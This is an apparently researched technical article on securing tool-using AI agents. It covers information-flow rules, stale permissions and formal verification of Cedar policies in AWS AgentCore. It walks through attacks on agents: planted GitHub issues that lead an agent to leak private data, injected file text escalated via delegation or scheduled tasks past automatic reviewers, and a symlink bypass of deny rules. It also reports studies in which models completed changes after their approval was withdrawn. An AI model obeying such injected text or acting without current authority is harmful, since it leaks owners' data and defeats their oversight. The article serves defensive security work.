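| Owner, through the agent | Open a pull request in the public repository | Allow |
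| Outsider | Read the pull request | Allow |

GitHub treats the agent's requests as the owner's because the server works on the owner's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. This gives the outsider a context gap, in which GitHub refuses the direct request for information but allows five other requests that together reveal it. Blocking any of the five would close the gap, but each is useful to the owner. A public project needs bug reports from strangers, and an agent that fixes bugs has to read the reports and propose changes. Invariant Labs calls this an architectural problem that GitHub cannot solve by patching the server alone.

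### The missing rule

GitHub decides whether to allow each request based on the principal, the action and the repository. Whether a pull request leaks something depends on what the agent read earlier in the session, which the request doesn't include. The owner needs a session-wide rule that once the agent has read private data, it may not write where outsiders can read.

Let A(x) be the audience of a resource x, meaning everyone who can read it. A session that has read x₁ to xₙ may write to y only if

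A(y) ⊆ A(x₁) ∩ A(x₂) ∩ … ∩ A(xₙ)

Suppose only the owner and one colleague can read the private repository. Once the agent has read it, the session may write only to places that nobody else can read, so the engine refuses the public pull request. If the agent had opened the pull request before reading the private repository, the engine would have allowed both calls, and nothing would have leaked. The engine can still decide one request at a time if the context includes the intersection so far. Kolhe's rule for shared channels works in the opposite direction, starting from a known audience and limiting what the agent may read.

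The condition applies regardless of what the agent writes, so after reading private data, the agent could not even thank a stranger for a bug report. This is restrictive, but the engine never has to detect disguised secrets in text. The operator also has to treat every channel that can carry data out as a write. A Microsoft article on information-flow control for agents suggests treating links to unapproved websites as public channels, because they can also leak data.

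In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the software developer Simon Willison described the attack as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out. The flow condition keeps private data out of public channels even when no one has planted instructions, so it also covers accidental leaks.

### Leaks without an attacker

*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organizations had published on GitHub. The developers had asked coding agents to show that a change to a screen worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for a pull request only through the browser, but the agents work from the command line, so some agents put the screenshots in public repositories. At one manufacturer, the images showed a utility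 company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

GitHub lacked a feature on the channel these agents used, so they found another way to finish the task. No access rule had blocked them. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames, where a rule on the company's GitHub organization would not apply. The company would have to enforce the flow condition on the developer's machine or in the agent's settings. Because the condition depends on who can read a repository, it would work even for one the agent had just created, which a list of forbidden repositories could not have included.

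### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Cost in usefulness | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token for one repository | More tokens to manage, and no tasks that span repositories | Other credentials within the agent's reach |
| One repository per session | A new session for each repository, even if both are public | Channels outside GitHub, and memory kept between sessions |
| Flow tracking | No public replies after a private read, unless somebody grants an exception | Sources and channels with wrong labels |
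| Human approval | Interruptions, and no unattended work | Approvals that people give out of habit |

A narrow token is the easiest remedy to enforce because GitHub blocks access to every repository outside the token's scope, whatever the agent tries. GitHub leaves the choice of scope to the user. Its setup instructions for the MCP server told people to enable the permissions "that you feel comfortable granting your AI tools". According to GitHub (2026), the server has automatically filtered its tools by the token's permissions since January 2026, but a token that covers both the public and private repositories still works for both.

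Invariant Labs considers narrow tokens too rigid for many agents and recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which its own product can enforce. Its sample rule simply compares the repositories named in earlier and later calls. The rule covers only certain GitHub operations, so an agent with an email tool could still send private data out.

Flow tracking depends on more parts of the system. In Microsoft's description, tools pass labels from their inputs to their results, the orchestrator carries the labels into later calls, and a policy engine checks them before each tool runs. SEAGENT's flow graph serves a similar purpose.

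Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls, according to Invariant Labs. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that confirmation protects users only if they check every detail of the action. Combining approval with flow tracking looks more promising than either alone. The system would ask for approval only when a write would break the flow condition, so the owner would see fewer prompts, each about data that might be leaving a private repository.

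### What GitHub offers now

GitHub does not seem to have replied publicly to the 2025 disclosure. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, akhilesharora found no official response, and a community member's reproduction of the problem, filed in August 2025, went stale. That same month, however, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would scan tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access keys and block any call that contained one. This protection is now on by default, according to GitHub's current documentation. GitHub acknowledged in the announcement that it does not stop leaks of other data, so it would not have blocked the salary in the demonstration.

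In December 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode, which hides issues and comments in public repositories unless their authors have permission to change the code. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested the option in August 2026. Lockdown mode should keep an outsider's planted issue from the agent, but it would also hide every genuine bug report from an outsider. DevClass raised this objection earlier in 2025, when someone proposed such a filter. Lockdown mode also still lets the agent move data from private to public repositories, so it would not prevent accidental leaks.

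GitHub has come closer to the missing rule in Agentic Workflows, a newer product that runs agents in response to events in a repository. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* gives data from each private repository a secrecy tag. If S is the set of tags on an agent or a resource, the agent may write to the resource only if

S(agent) ⊆ S(resource)

Under the rule, an agent that carries a private repository's tag could not write to a public page, because the page has no such tags. But GitHub Next wrote that the product tracked the tags without enforcing the rule, and that its filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos".

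Levi's *GitLost* demonstrated such a leak in July 2026. A workflow that answered issues in a public repository could also read private repositories, and an outsider's issue led it to post a private file in a public comment. According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, one guard controlled which repositories the agent could read, and another allowed it to write only a comment but didn't restrict the content. Some developers objected that the researchers had themselves given the workflow a token for private repositories, against GitHub's advice. A narrower token would have prevented the leak, but an organization that uses one broad token for convenience is exposed in the same way.

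The gateway in front of these agents can require matching tags before it allows a write. In the settings GitHub documents, however, a workflow that is allowed to read all repositories gets an output channel that accepts everything, so the check does not restrict the agents with the broadest read access.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the flaw had no fix in code. The gateway's specification already defined controls on private-to-public flows, and GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change of 12 July, then let workflow authors opt out of them. The opt-out suggests that the controls apply by default. If so, the gateway now enforces a version of the missing rule, but only for traffic that passes through it.

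### One resource under several names

A rule about a resource works only if the engine can identify that resource in a request, even when it has several names. For example, a program that opens a symbolic link gets the file the link points to. If a rule denies access to that file by name and the engine compares only names, a request that uses the link can pass. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) records a low-severity case, CVE-2025-59829, in which the coding agent Claude Code did not account for symbolic links when it checked deny rules. Version 1.0.120 fixed the fault.

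The remedy is to resolve every name to one canonical identity before deciding. Let n be the name in the request and canon(n) the resource to which it leads. The engine should then compute

D(principal, action, canon(n), context)

The names in the rules need the same treatment, or a rule that names a link will never match the target. The tool must also open the resource that the engine checked, without looking up the name again, because the link may have changed since the check.

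Deny rules are especially vulnerable to this problem because they allow any name they don't cover. An allow rule for a folder can also fail if the folder contains a link that leads out of it. Even a fully resolved path may not be unique, because some file systems let one file have two equally valid paths. In that case, the file system's internal number for the file identifies the file more reliably than its path.

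Repositories can also change names. GitHub normally redirects a renamed repository's old address to the new one, so a rule that compares names could treat one repository as two. Invariant Labs' session rule would then refuse access unnecessarily, while a rule that denies access to the repository under its old name could allow a leak through the new name. It is safer for a rule to use the permanent number that GitHub gives each repository.

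### Authority that tools inherit from their environment

An agent with a narrow GitHub token may still have other powers. Its tools inherit whatever the machine they run on provides, such as stored credentials, network connections and file permissions. Security engineers call this ambient authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a cloud-hosted agent as a model, a set of tools, an execution environment and the authority available to it. The risk arises when this authority exceeds what the task requires and the tools operate with the excess. For example, if an agent's container holds credentials for the company's cloud storage, any shell command the agent runs can use them.

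An agent can also gain authority through build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and release code. An agent confined to a sandbox may be allowed to start a pipeline that has credentials for live systems. The pipeline can then make changes that the agent could not make itself.

Goel tested four such risks on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and five tools, with ten runs of each scenario before and after adding a defence:

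| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a more powerful tool than it needs | List of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A repository file contains hostile instructions | Content filter | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The environment contains credentials | Removing them | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

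The scenarios were synthetic, so the rates don't indicate how often real agents misbehave, but the comparison between defences is more informative. Removing the credentials worked because the agent cannot use credentials it doesn't have, and the agent still completed every task. The content filter did worst because hostile instructions are hard to tell from legitimate text. The result for pipeline scripts depends on how well the policy check recognizes a bad script. Ten clean runs are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

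Removing credentials helps only if no tool can still reach them. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in GitHub workflows, could remove credentials from one tool's environment while another tool could still read them. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement for Agentic Workflows. A gateway in a separate container holds the credentials for MCP servers, and a proxy holds those for the language model. The agent's container has neither set, so the agent can't reveal them, but it can still use the access they give. In the GitLost demonstration, the agent published a private file without holding the token used to read it.

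## Scheduled tasks and stored goals: permission checked at one time and used at another

Keeping credentials out of an agent's container stops the agent from revealing them, but the permission behind a credential may no longer hold when the agent uses it. A permission can go out of date because the right ends or the thing it applies to changes.

Suppose an analyst's agent receives a token at 11 a.m. that is valid until 1 p.m. At noon the company withdraws the analyst's access to the sales database. The agent queries the database at 12:30 and gets an answer, because the server checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired. The withdrawal therefore doesn't take effect until the token expires at 1 p.m.

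Now suppose nobody's rights change. At 9:00 an agent shows its user a script, and the user approves running it. At 9:01 a colleague edits the script. At 9:02 the agent runs it, including commands the user never saw.

Both timelines contain a fault called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), in which a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. Let D₁ be the engine's decision under the rights in force at the check, with resource r₁ and context c₁, and let D₂, r₂ and c₂ be their counterparts at the moment of use. The fault occurs when

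D₁(p, a, r₁, c₁) = allow but D₂(p, a, r₂, c₂) = deny

and the call goes ahead on the first answer. The MCP servers that reused Ana's login for Ben applied a permission to the wrong caller. Here the caller is the right one, but the permission is out of date.

### How agents widen the gap

Operating systems have long had this fault, typically when someone replaces a file after a program checks it but before the program uses it. An agent leaves more time for such a change because its model can take seconds or longer to choose each step. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the fault in LLM agents. A later survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only one other paper on it.

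Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which Ji and colleagues also used to test SEAGENT against attacks. They removed tasks about prompt injection and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, leaving 66. In 56 of these, one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. The researchers labeled these tasks by hand to mark where such a change could matter, whether or not one happened.

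The study tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own. Fusing two calls into one worked much better, because it removed the model's reasoning step between them. With all three defences in place, the average gap between the calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

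The combination also reduced the share of executed runs with the fault from 12% to 8%. With 66 tasks, the difference is about three runs, which is weak evidence. Lilienthal and Hong also don't explain why the fault appeared in 55 plans but only 12% of executed runs.

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the fault to be widespread in ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. For example, an agent might decide to buy an item because its price is below the user's limit, but the price on the page might change before the agent clicks. Browsers offer no standard way to freeze a page while an agent decides. The researchers' defence records changes to the page during planning and checks that record just before the agent acts, which shortens the gap between check and action to around a tenth of a second. This makes an intervening change less likely, but ruling it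 out requires making the check and the action one indivisible step.

### Approvals that no longer apply

Checking whether the resource has changed does not help when somebody withdraws the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes an agent that prepares a software release and then loses its only approval. The software and its destination have not changed, so a check on them passes and the release goes out.

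Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for fixed flaws in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In each, an approval did not cover what the agent then did. In five of them, something changed between the approval and the action. For instance, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after it was approved, and carried out a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered the full action, for example because it omitted a command's arguments. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere.

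He also tested whether agents would notice for themselves that they had lost their authority. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent finished the task without authority. Each model had 36 runs per column, but Fable's provider refused some requests, so Fable's figures cover only the runs it answered.

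| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The first column is partly a product of the design, because the agents couldn't discover some of the changes. But in 14 of the 36 runs their ordinary tools could have revealed the change, and the four models with complete data still acted without authority in 8 to 13 of these. A notice almost eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. A status tool helped much less, mainly because most models often didn't use it.

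An owner can also withdraw approval after the agent last checks for it, so Santos-Grueiro argues that the service making the change must check approval when it makes the change. Existing benchmarks can hide the need for this check. When he added late revocations to three customer service tasks, the official scorer gave full marks for the unauthorized changes because it evaluated only the final state of the database.

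### Stored text that returns as the user's words

A scheduled task can extend the time between a permission check and the permission's use from seconds to days. It can also lose the record of who requested it. The harness, the software around an agent's model, assembles the text that the model reads before each step. Vendors train models to give the highest priority to instructions from the vendor or developer, then to the user's messages, and the lowest to tool results, which the model should treat as information, not as orders.

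An agent can use a tool to save a goal or schedule a task, and the harness later puts the saved text into the conversation as a user message. If the agent took the text from a file or web page, the text goes from having the lowest level of authority to having the user's, although the user never wrote or approved it.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. The researchers set 13 harmful objectives, such as stealing data or deleting files, and placed the hostile text in project files the agent would read. When the text stayed at the lowest rank, three known attack methods mostly failed. The best achieved 7 of the 13 objectives on Gemini CLI and no more than one on any other product.

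But when an agent delegated the task to a second agent, whose harness presented it as a user message, all six products carried out all 13 objectives. Three of the products have an automatic reviewer, a model that approves or blocks each proposed action, and the attacks achieved every objective even with the reviewer on. In one case, the reviewer rated an action as high-risk but allowed it because it treated the delegated text as the user's explicit approval.

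The researchers then tested four paths through stored goals and schedules:

| Product | Stored item | Automatic reviewer | Objectives achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Scheduled task | Off | 13 of 13 |
| Codex | Goal | Off | 13 of 13 |
| Codex | Scheduled task | On | 13 of 13 |
| Qwen Code | Scheduled task | On | 13 of 13 |

These totals show what an attacker could achieve, not how often an attempt would work. In the delegation tests, which allowed up to ten attempts per objective, the success rate per attempt ranged from 31.7% to 100%. He and colleagues switched off the reviewer for two of the paths because the harnesses on those paths don't show the reviewer the stored text as a user message. The tests therefore don't show whether the reviewer would have blocked those attacks.

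Qwen Code handles goals more cautiously than schedules. Only the user can set a goal, and the harness reminds the agent only that one exists. The agent then fetches the text with a tool call, so the text should keep the low rank of a tool result.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, model the assembly of this text more generally. They describe each source as

S = (s, ρ, σ)

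where s is the content, ρ its role (the rank described above) and σ its scope, meaning how widely the harness will use it. The scopes, from narrowest to widest, are one session, one project and all of a user's projects. If content from source j reappears in source k in much the same form, it escalates in role when ρⱼ < ρₖ and in scope when σⱼ < σₖ. For example, text from a web page normally disappears when the session ends. If the agent copies the text into a memory file that the harness loads at every start, the text can influence work that begins weeks later.

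Li and colleagues built a program that confirmed 282 sources of context in 12 harnesses, 183 of which entered at the highest rank. It then tested 1,761 routes by which text might move to a higher role or wider scope. In the first run, an instruction in the lower source told the agent to copy that instruction into the higher source. The program then deleted the original and started a second run with an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, agents followed the copied instruction on 1,034 routes. The researchers consider this a lower bound because a person could write more persuasive text. But the instructions were harmless, such as adding a tag to a reply, and a model might resist harmful ones more often.

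Li and colleagues recommend that vendors publish a "context manifest" listing every source with its role and scope. Auditors could use it to see where to look, but it wouldn't stop text from gaining authority. The developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions to reduce the threats the researchers reported.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for stored text is to save its origin with it. If P₀ is the text's rank when it first reaches the agent and Pₜ its rank when the harness brings it back, the harness should ensure that

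Pₜ ≤ P₀

SEAGENT's memory similarly stores past results with their source. This is harder to do for scheduled tasks because agents usually write them in their own words, drawing on both the user's request and material they have read. Giving the task the lowest rank among its sources is safe, but the model may then decline to carry out a legitimate nightly job. The harness could instead show the user the exact text before saving it and give it the user's rank only after approval. This adds one approval prompt per task and works only if the user reads the text.

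An origin label doesn't show whether the person still has the right to make the request, so the engine has to check again when the task runs. For the contractor's overnight export, the engine can check the contractor's current rights at 2 a.m. but apply the office-hours condition to the time the job was queued. This catches a dismissal at 5 p.m. without blocking harmless jobs just because they run at night. The company must store the queueing time where the contractor can't alter it, and accept that some jobs will fail at night, when nobody is there to fix them.

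A second check can also block safe actions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of an agent about to publish a data snapshot. A routine audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, so a check on the version blocks publication in either case. A check on whether the snapshot is still valid blocks publication only after the failed validation. But to write that check, the policy's author has to know which facts matter, and leaving one out can let an unsafe action through.

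Short-lived tokens limit the damage when a server doesn't check current rights. If a token lasts L minutes, a revoked right can remain usable for up to L minutes, or about L/2 on average if revocations come at random moments. But cutting L from 60 to 5 means that an agent running around the clock must renew its token 288 times a day instead of 24. The authorization server must also look up the user's rights at each renewal, or the new token will still include the revoked right.

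*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token can outlast its task or expire in the middle of it. The remedies it lists include limiting how often an agent may use a credential and revoking credentials in response to events. It also warns that asking people for approval too often leads them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, which then become outdated too.

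An approval should also apply only to the exact call that the user saw, including its arguments and, for a script, a fingerprint of the file's contents. In the 9 a.m. example, the edited script would have a different fingerprint, so the agent would have to ask again. Santos-Grueiro requires one approval to satisfy every condition at the moment of the change, because separate checks can be satisfied by different approvals. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and still stands, while approval 4 covered version 8 but its owner has withdrawn it. A program that checks separately for any standing approval and any approval of version 8 finds both and allows a change that nobody currently approves.

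If one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets, his system issues a single-use permission for the exact change. The ticket service uses up this permission in the same indivisible step as the write. The permission can still work after a revocation until it expires, so the delay is short but not zero. His checking program added an average of less than a millisecond to operations of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler authorizer that used the same permissions.

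The larger problem arises when several agents work on the same item. In each batch of sixteen programs that tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change altered the version that the other fifteen had permission to change. In another test, agents submitted two approved changes to a ticket together, and the first invalidated the approval for the second.

### Rules about the time of day

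Languages such as Cedar can express rules that permit an action only during office hours. Such a rule delays the action but doesn't prevent it, because anyone refused at night can wait until morning. Waiting takes an agent no effort, since it can schedule the call for the first permitted minute.

Such a rule still provides some protection if conditions differ during the permitted hours, for instance because a supervisor is watching. The policy should then check directly whether a supervisor is watching, because there may be none during the same hours on a public holiday.

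An agent can't get around a deadline by waiting, but it can by storing a request before the deadline and running it afterward. Under AWS's sample rule against refunds more than 90 days after an order, an agent might queue a refund on day 89 and run it on day 92. The rule's owner has to specify whether the request date or the run date counts. The request date seems fairer to a customer who asked in time, provided that the employee who approved the refund is still allowed to approve it on day 92.

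## Amazon's AgentCore: proving what a policy permits

Once the owner of a refund rule has decided which date counts, the written rule may not match that decision. Testing catches some mistakes, but a tester can try only a few of the possible requests. AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, also translates a company's access rules into a logical formula. A program then either finds a request that violates a stated condition or proves that no possible request does. The proof does not establish whether the facts in a request are true or what several requests can achieve together.

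### How the gateway decides

AWS made AgentCore's policy feature generally available in March 2026 (as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) records). For a call such as John's refund, AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the gateway builds the four-part request that the Cedar engine receives:

| Part | Where the gateway gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | User ID in the login token | user-123 |
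| Action | Name of the tool | Process a refund |
| Resource | The gateway itself | The refund gateway |
| Context | Arguments of the tool call | Order 12345, $450 |

The token's other entries, such as the user's role, become tags on the principal. The resource is the gateway, whereas in a hospital's rules it would be the patient's record. The order appears only as a number among the tool's arguments. A rule can test any details about the order included in the tool call, but nothing in the request connects that number to the retailer's records.

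When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway also leaves out those that the rules would always deny. It finds them by partial evaluation, in which the engine fills in the known facts, leaves the others open, and simplifies the rules. Suppose only John may process refunds, and only below $500. If the token identifies the user as Mary, the condition "the user is John and the amount is below 500" becomes "false and the amount is below 500". This is false for every amount, so the gateway leaves the refund tool off Mary's list. For John, the condition becomes "the amount is below 500", so the tool stays on his list, although a call for $600 will fail.

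The gateway protects a forbidden tool by denying calls to it, and hiding the tool mostly saves the agent some futile attempts. AWS argues that hiding a tool eliminates a class of risk because an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists. This is a little too strong, since an agent could learn the tool's name from a document, a stored memory or another agent, and the gateway would then have to deny the call.

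### A rule and its formula

This short Cedar rule permits refunds below $500 unless the customer paid with a gift card:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount < 500 }
unless { context.input.giftCard };
```

The rule begins with either permit or forbid. The parentheses contain the scope, which can limit the rule to certain principals, actions and resources. This rule restricts only the action, so it covers any user and any gateway. The conditions come last.

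Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe how a rule becomes a formula. They join the scope and the conditions with "and" (∧), and put "not" (¬) in front of an unless condition. The rule above becomes

P = (action is ProcessRefund) ∧ (amount < 500) ∧ ¬giftCard

A company usually has many rules. If P₁ to Pₘ are its permit rules and F₁ to Fₙ its forbid rules, then with "or" written as ∨, the whole set allows a request when

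Allow = (P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₘ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ)

The first bracket expresses Cedar's default deny, and the second half lets any forbid rule override the permits. A rule that produces an error counts as not true, so the formula also covers requests that are allowed because a forbid rule produced an error.

An SMT solver takes a formula with unknowns and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. For a Cedar policy, the unknowns are the user, the tool's arguments and the groups that people belong to. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, so an order quantity alone has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. The solver works from the conditions instead of trying each value, just as a person can see that no number is both above 10 and below 5 without checking every number.

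To check a property, the policy's owner has to phrase it as a search for a request that violates it. For example, to confirm that nobody can refund $500 or more, the owner has the solver look for an allowed refund of at least $500. Any refund it finds is a concrete example of the mistake. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every request.

Such searches can fail to finish when the policy is written in an ordinary programming language. Cedar has no loops and no stored state, which removes most of the difficulty, but groups cause a subtler problem. Without a rule against circular membership, a solver might report a violation in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A, which Cedar doesn't permit. Applying that rule to every possible team can prevent the solver from reaching an answer, so Cutler and colleagues apply it only to the users, teams and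 resources that the policy refers to, which are always finite in number.

The paper shows that the resulting analysis is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the solver finds two policies equivalent, they are. Completeness means that every counterexample it produces is a request that could occur. Translating and solving the questions took an average of 75.1 milliseconds for the policies of three sample applications. Those policy sets were small, so the average is weak evidence of how long the analysis would take for an AgentCore engine at its limit of 1,000 policies.

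### Rules that never apply, always apply or cancel each other

AWS's article on its choice of Cedar includes several faulty rules, which are simple enough to check by hand. Let t be the customer's tier, a the refund amount and n the order quantity.

One rule should let gold and platinum customers have refunds of up to $1,000, but its author wrote "and" where "or" was meant. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

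t = Gold ∧ t = Platinum ∧ ¬(a > 1000)

No tier is both gold and platinum, so there is no solution at any amount, and the rule never permits anything. Customers would soon notice this mistake because they would get no refunds.

Nobody is likely to complain about the opposite fault. A rule for bulk discounts applies when

n ≥ 100 ∨ n < 100 ∨ t = Platinum

To check whether the rule always applies, one looks for a request on which it fails. All three parts would have to be false, which would require n to be both below 100 and at least 100. That is impossible, so the rule gives everybody the discount. The reference to platinum customers makes the rule look selective but doesn't affect the decision.

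A rule can also be sound by itself and have no effect in company. AWS pairs a permit rule for gold customers' refunds below $100 with a forbid rule for gold and platinum customers' refunds below $500. For the permit rule to achieve anything, some request must match it without matching the forbid rule:

(t = Gold ∧ a < 100) ∧ ¬((t = Gold ∨ t = Platinum) ∧ a < 500)

The first bracket requires the customer to be gold and a to be below 100. For a gold customer, the second bracket requires a to be at least 500. No request satisfies both, so the forbid rule cancels the permit completely. If these are the only rules, gold customers can't get refunds of $500 or more either, because no rule permits them. Perhaps whoever wrote the forbid rule meant to stop large refunds and reversed the comparison.

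When a company attaches rules to a gateway, AgentCore analyses the whole set. If it finds a logical error, it rejects the rules and returns a description of the problem. It runs similar checks on rules that a language model has drafted from an English description.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* also describes the "shadowed" permit, which allows only requests that another permit already allows. It does no harm while in place, but if an administrator deletes it to revoke someone's access, that person keeps the access because the other permit still applies.

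### An edit that looks stricter

Most rules change after they are written, and a change can be harder to judge than a new rule. In AWS's example, a retailer gives a discount on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An editor then adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This extends the discount to limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, even though an added condition can look like an added restriction.

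Let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The two versions are

Old = (n ≥ 50) ∧ ¬L

New = (n ≥ 50) ∧ ¬(L ∧ n > 200)

To see whether the edit grants anything, one asks whether there is a request that the new policy allows and the old one denied:

New ∧ ¬Old

This can be solved in four steps:

1. The new policy allows the request, so n is at least 50.
2. The old policy denied it, so either n was below 50 or the order included a limited-edition product. Step 1 excludes the first possibility, so L is true.
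3. The new policy's exception must not apply. Since L is true, n must be 200 or less.
4. Every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items is therefore a solution.

AWS uses an order of 73 items as its example, and the same holds for the other 150 quantities in the range. Adding the condition made the exception apply in fewer cases, so the policy permitted more.

The opposite question is whether the old policy allowed anything that the new one denies. Such a request would have n ≥ 50 and no limited-edition product. The new policy denies an order of that size only if it includes one, so no such request exists. The two answers together determine how the policies compare:

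| Does the new policy allow something the old one denied? | Does it deny something the old one allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| Yes | No | More permissive |
| No | Yes | Less permissive |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

For this edit, AWS's tool reports that the discount rule has become more permissive and that the refund rule in the same policy set is unchanged. The tool can't determine whether the retailer wanted this. In AWS's example, it also reports only a result for each action, not a specific request like the order of 73 items. Cutler and colleagues turn the solver's answer into such a request, which seems more useful to a reviewer. A sales manager may not understand what "more permissive" means in practice but can easily decide whether somebody who buys 73 limited-edition items should get a discount.

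Rewriting a policy to make it easier to read can also remove access by accident. AWS splits one rule of a photo-sharing application into three. The original rule let owners see all their photos and let everybody see public ones. The new version includes a rule that forbids viewing private photos, and because a forbid overrides every permit, owners can no longer see their own private photos. The comparison returns "less permissive". When AWS replaces the forbid with an exception inside the rule for public photos, the comparison shows that the policies are equivalent.

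### Earlier tools for analysing policies

Researchers used solvers to answer such questions long before there were AI agents to control. In the 2000s, Graham Hughes and Tevfik Bultan translated policies in XACML, an XML-based standard for access rules, into formulas for a SAT solver, which works only with true-or-false variables. They could then check whether one policy allowed more than another. In 2005, Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented Margrave, a tool they built to compare two versions of a policy and find the requests on which they differ. They called this change-impact analysis, and the question about the 73 items is an example.

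Zelkova, which Amazon's engineers described in 2018, translates the AWS cloud's access policies into SMT formulas, which can include text and numbers. Customers use it through a service that warns them when outsiders can reach their data. AWS published the Cedar Analysis tools in June 2025 (AWS News, *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, 2025). The tools are the compiler that produces the formulas and a command-line program that runs the checks described above.

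AWS presents the command-line program as a demonstration with some basic checks. To prove a property of its own, such as "no contractor ever exports a restricted file", a company has to build that check with the compiler.

### What a proof about single requests leaves out

The company whose contractor queued an overnight export could build this check. The solver would look for an allowed export with a contractor as its principal and the restricted folder as its target. It would find none, because both of the contractor's rows for that folder end in a denial, so it would prove the property. The contractor would still receive the files the next morning, because the proof covers only requests made as a contractor, and the export runs under the service account. To find this context gap, an analyst would have to describe both the rules and the job queue, including who receives a job's output.

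The proof also covers only calls that pass through the gateway. The operator can close other routes by making the refund tool accept calls only from the gateway and removing the agent's access to any credentials for the payment system.

A policy engine in AgentCore can also run in LOG_ONLY mode, which records its decisions without enforcing them. Before a launch, this lets a company see which legitimate calls a new rule would block. But the solver's checks give the same results whether or not the engine enforces its decisions, so a company could have a proof that its policy forbids large refunds while its agent still issues them. A denial in the logs may also belong to a call that went through, so anyone reading them needs to check which mode the engine was in.

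A $500 limit blocks a $600 refund but permits ten refunds of $499, which cost the retailer $4,990. The engine correctly allows each one, and a Cedar rule can't add them up because it has no access to earlier requests. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes similar cases in which every call passes, such as an agent that makes dozens of trades in a loop until it exceeds its risk limit, or one that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

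AWS addresses this with Dogwood, a policy language released in August 2026 that extends Cedar with conditions on what an agent has already done. A rule can require an earlier approval, count calls or keep a running total. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that forbids a transfer that would bring the session's total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more. The retailer could similarly forbid a refund that would bring the 24-hour total to $1,000 or more. Two refunds of $499 would pass, but a third would fail because it would raise the total to $1,497.

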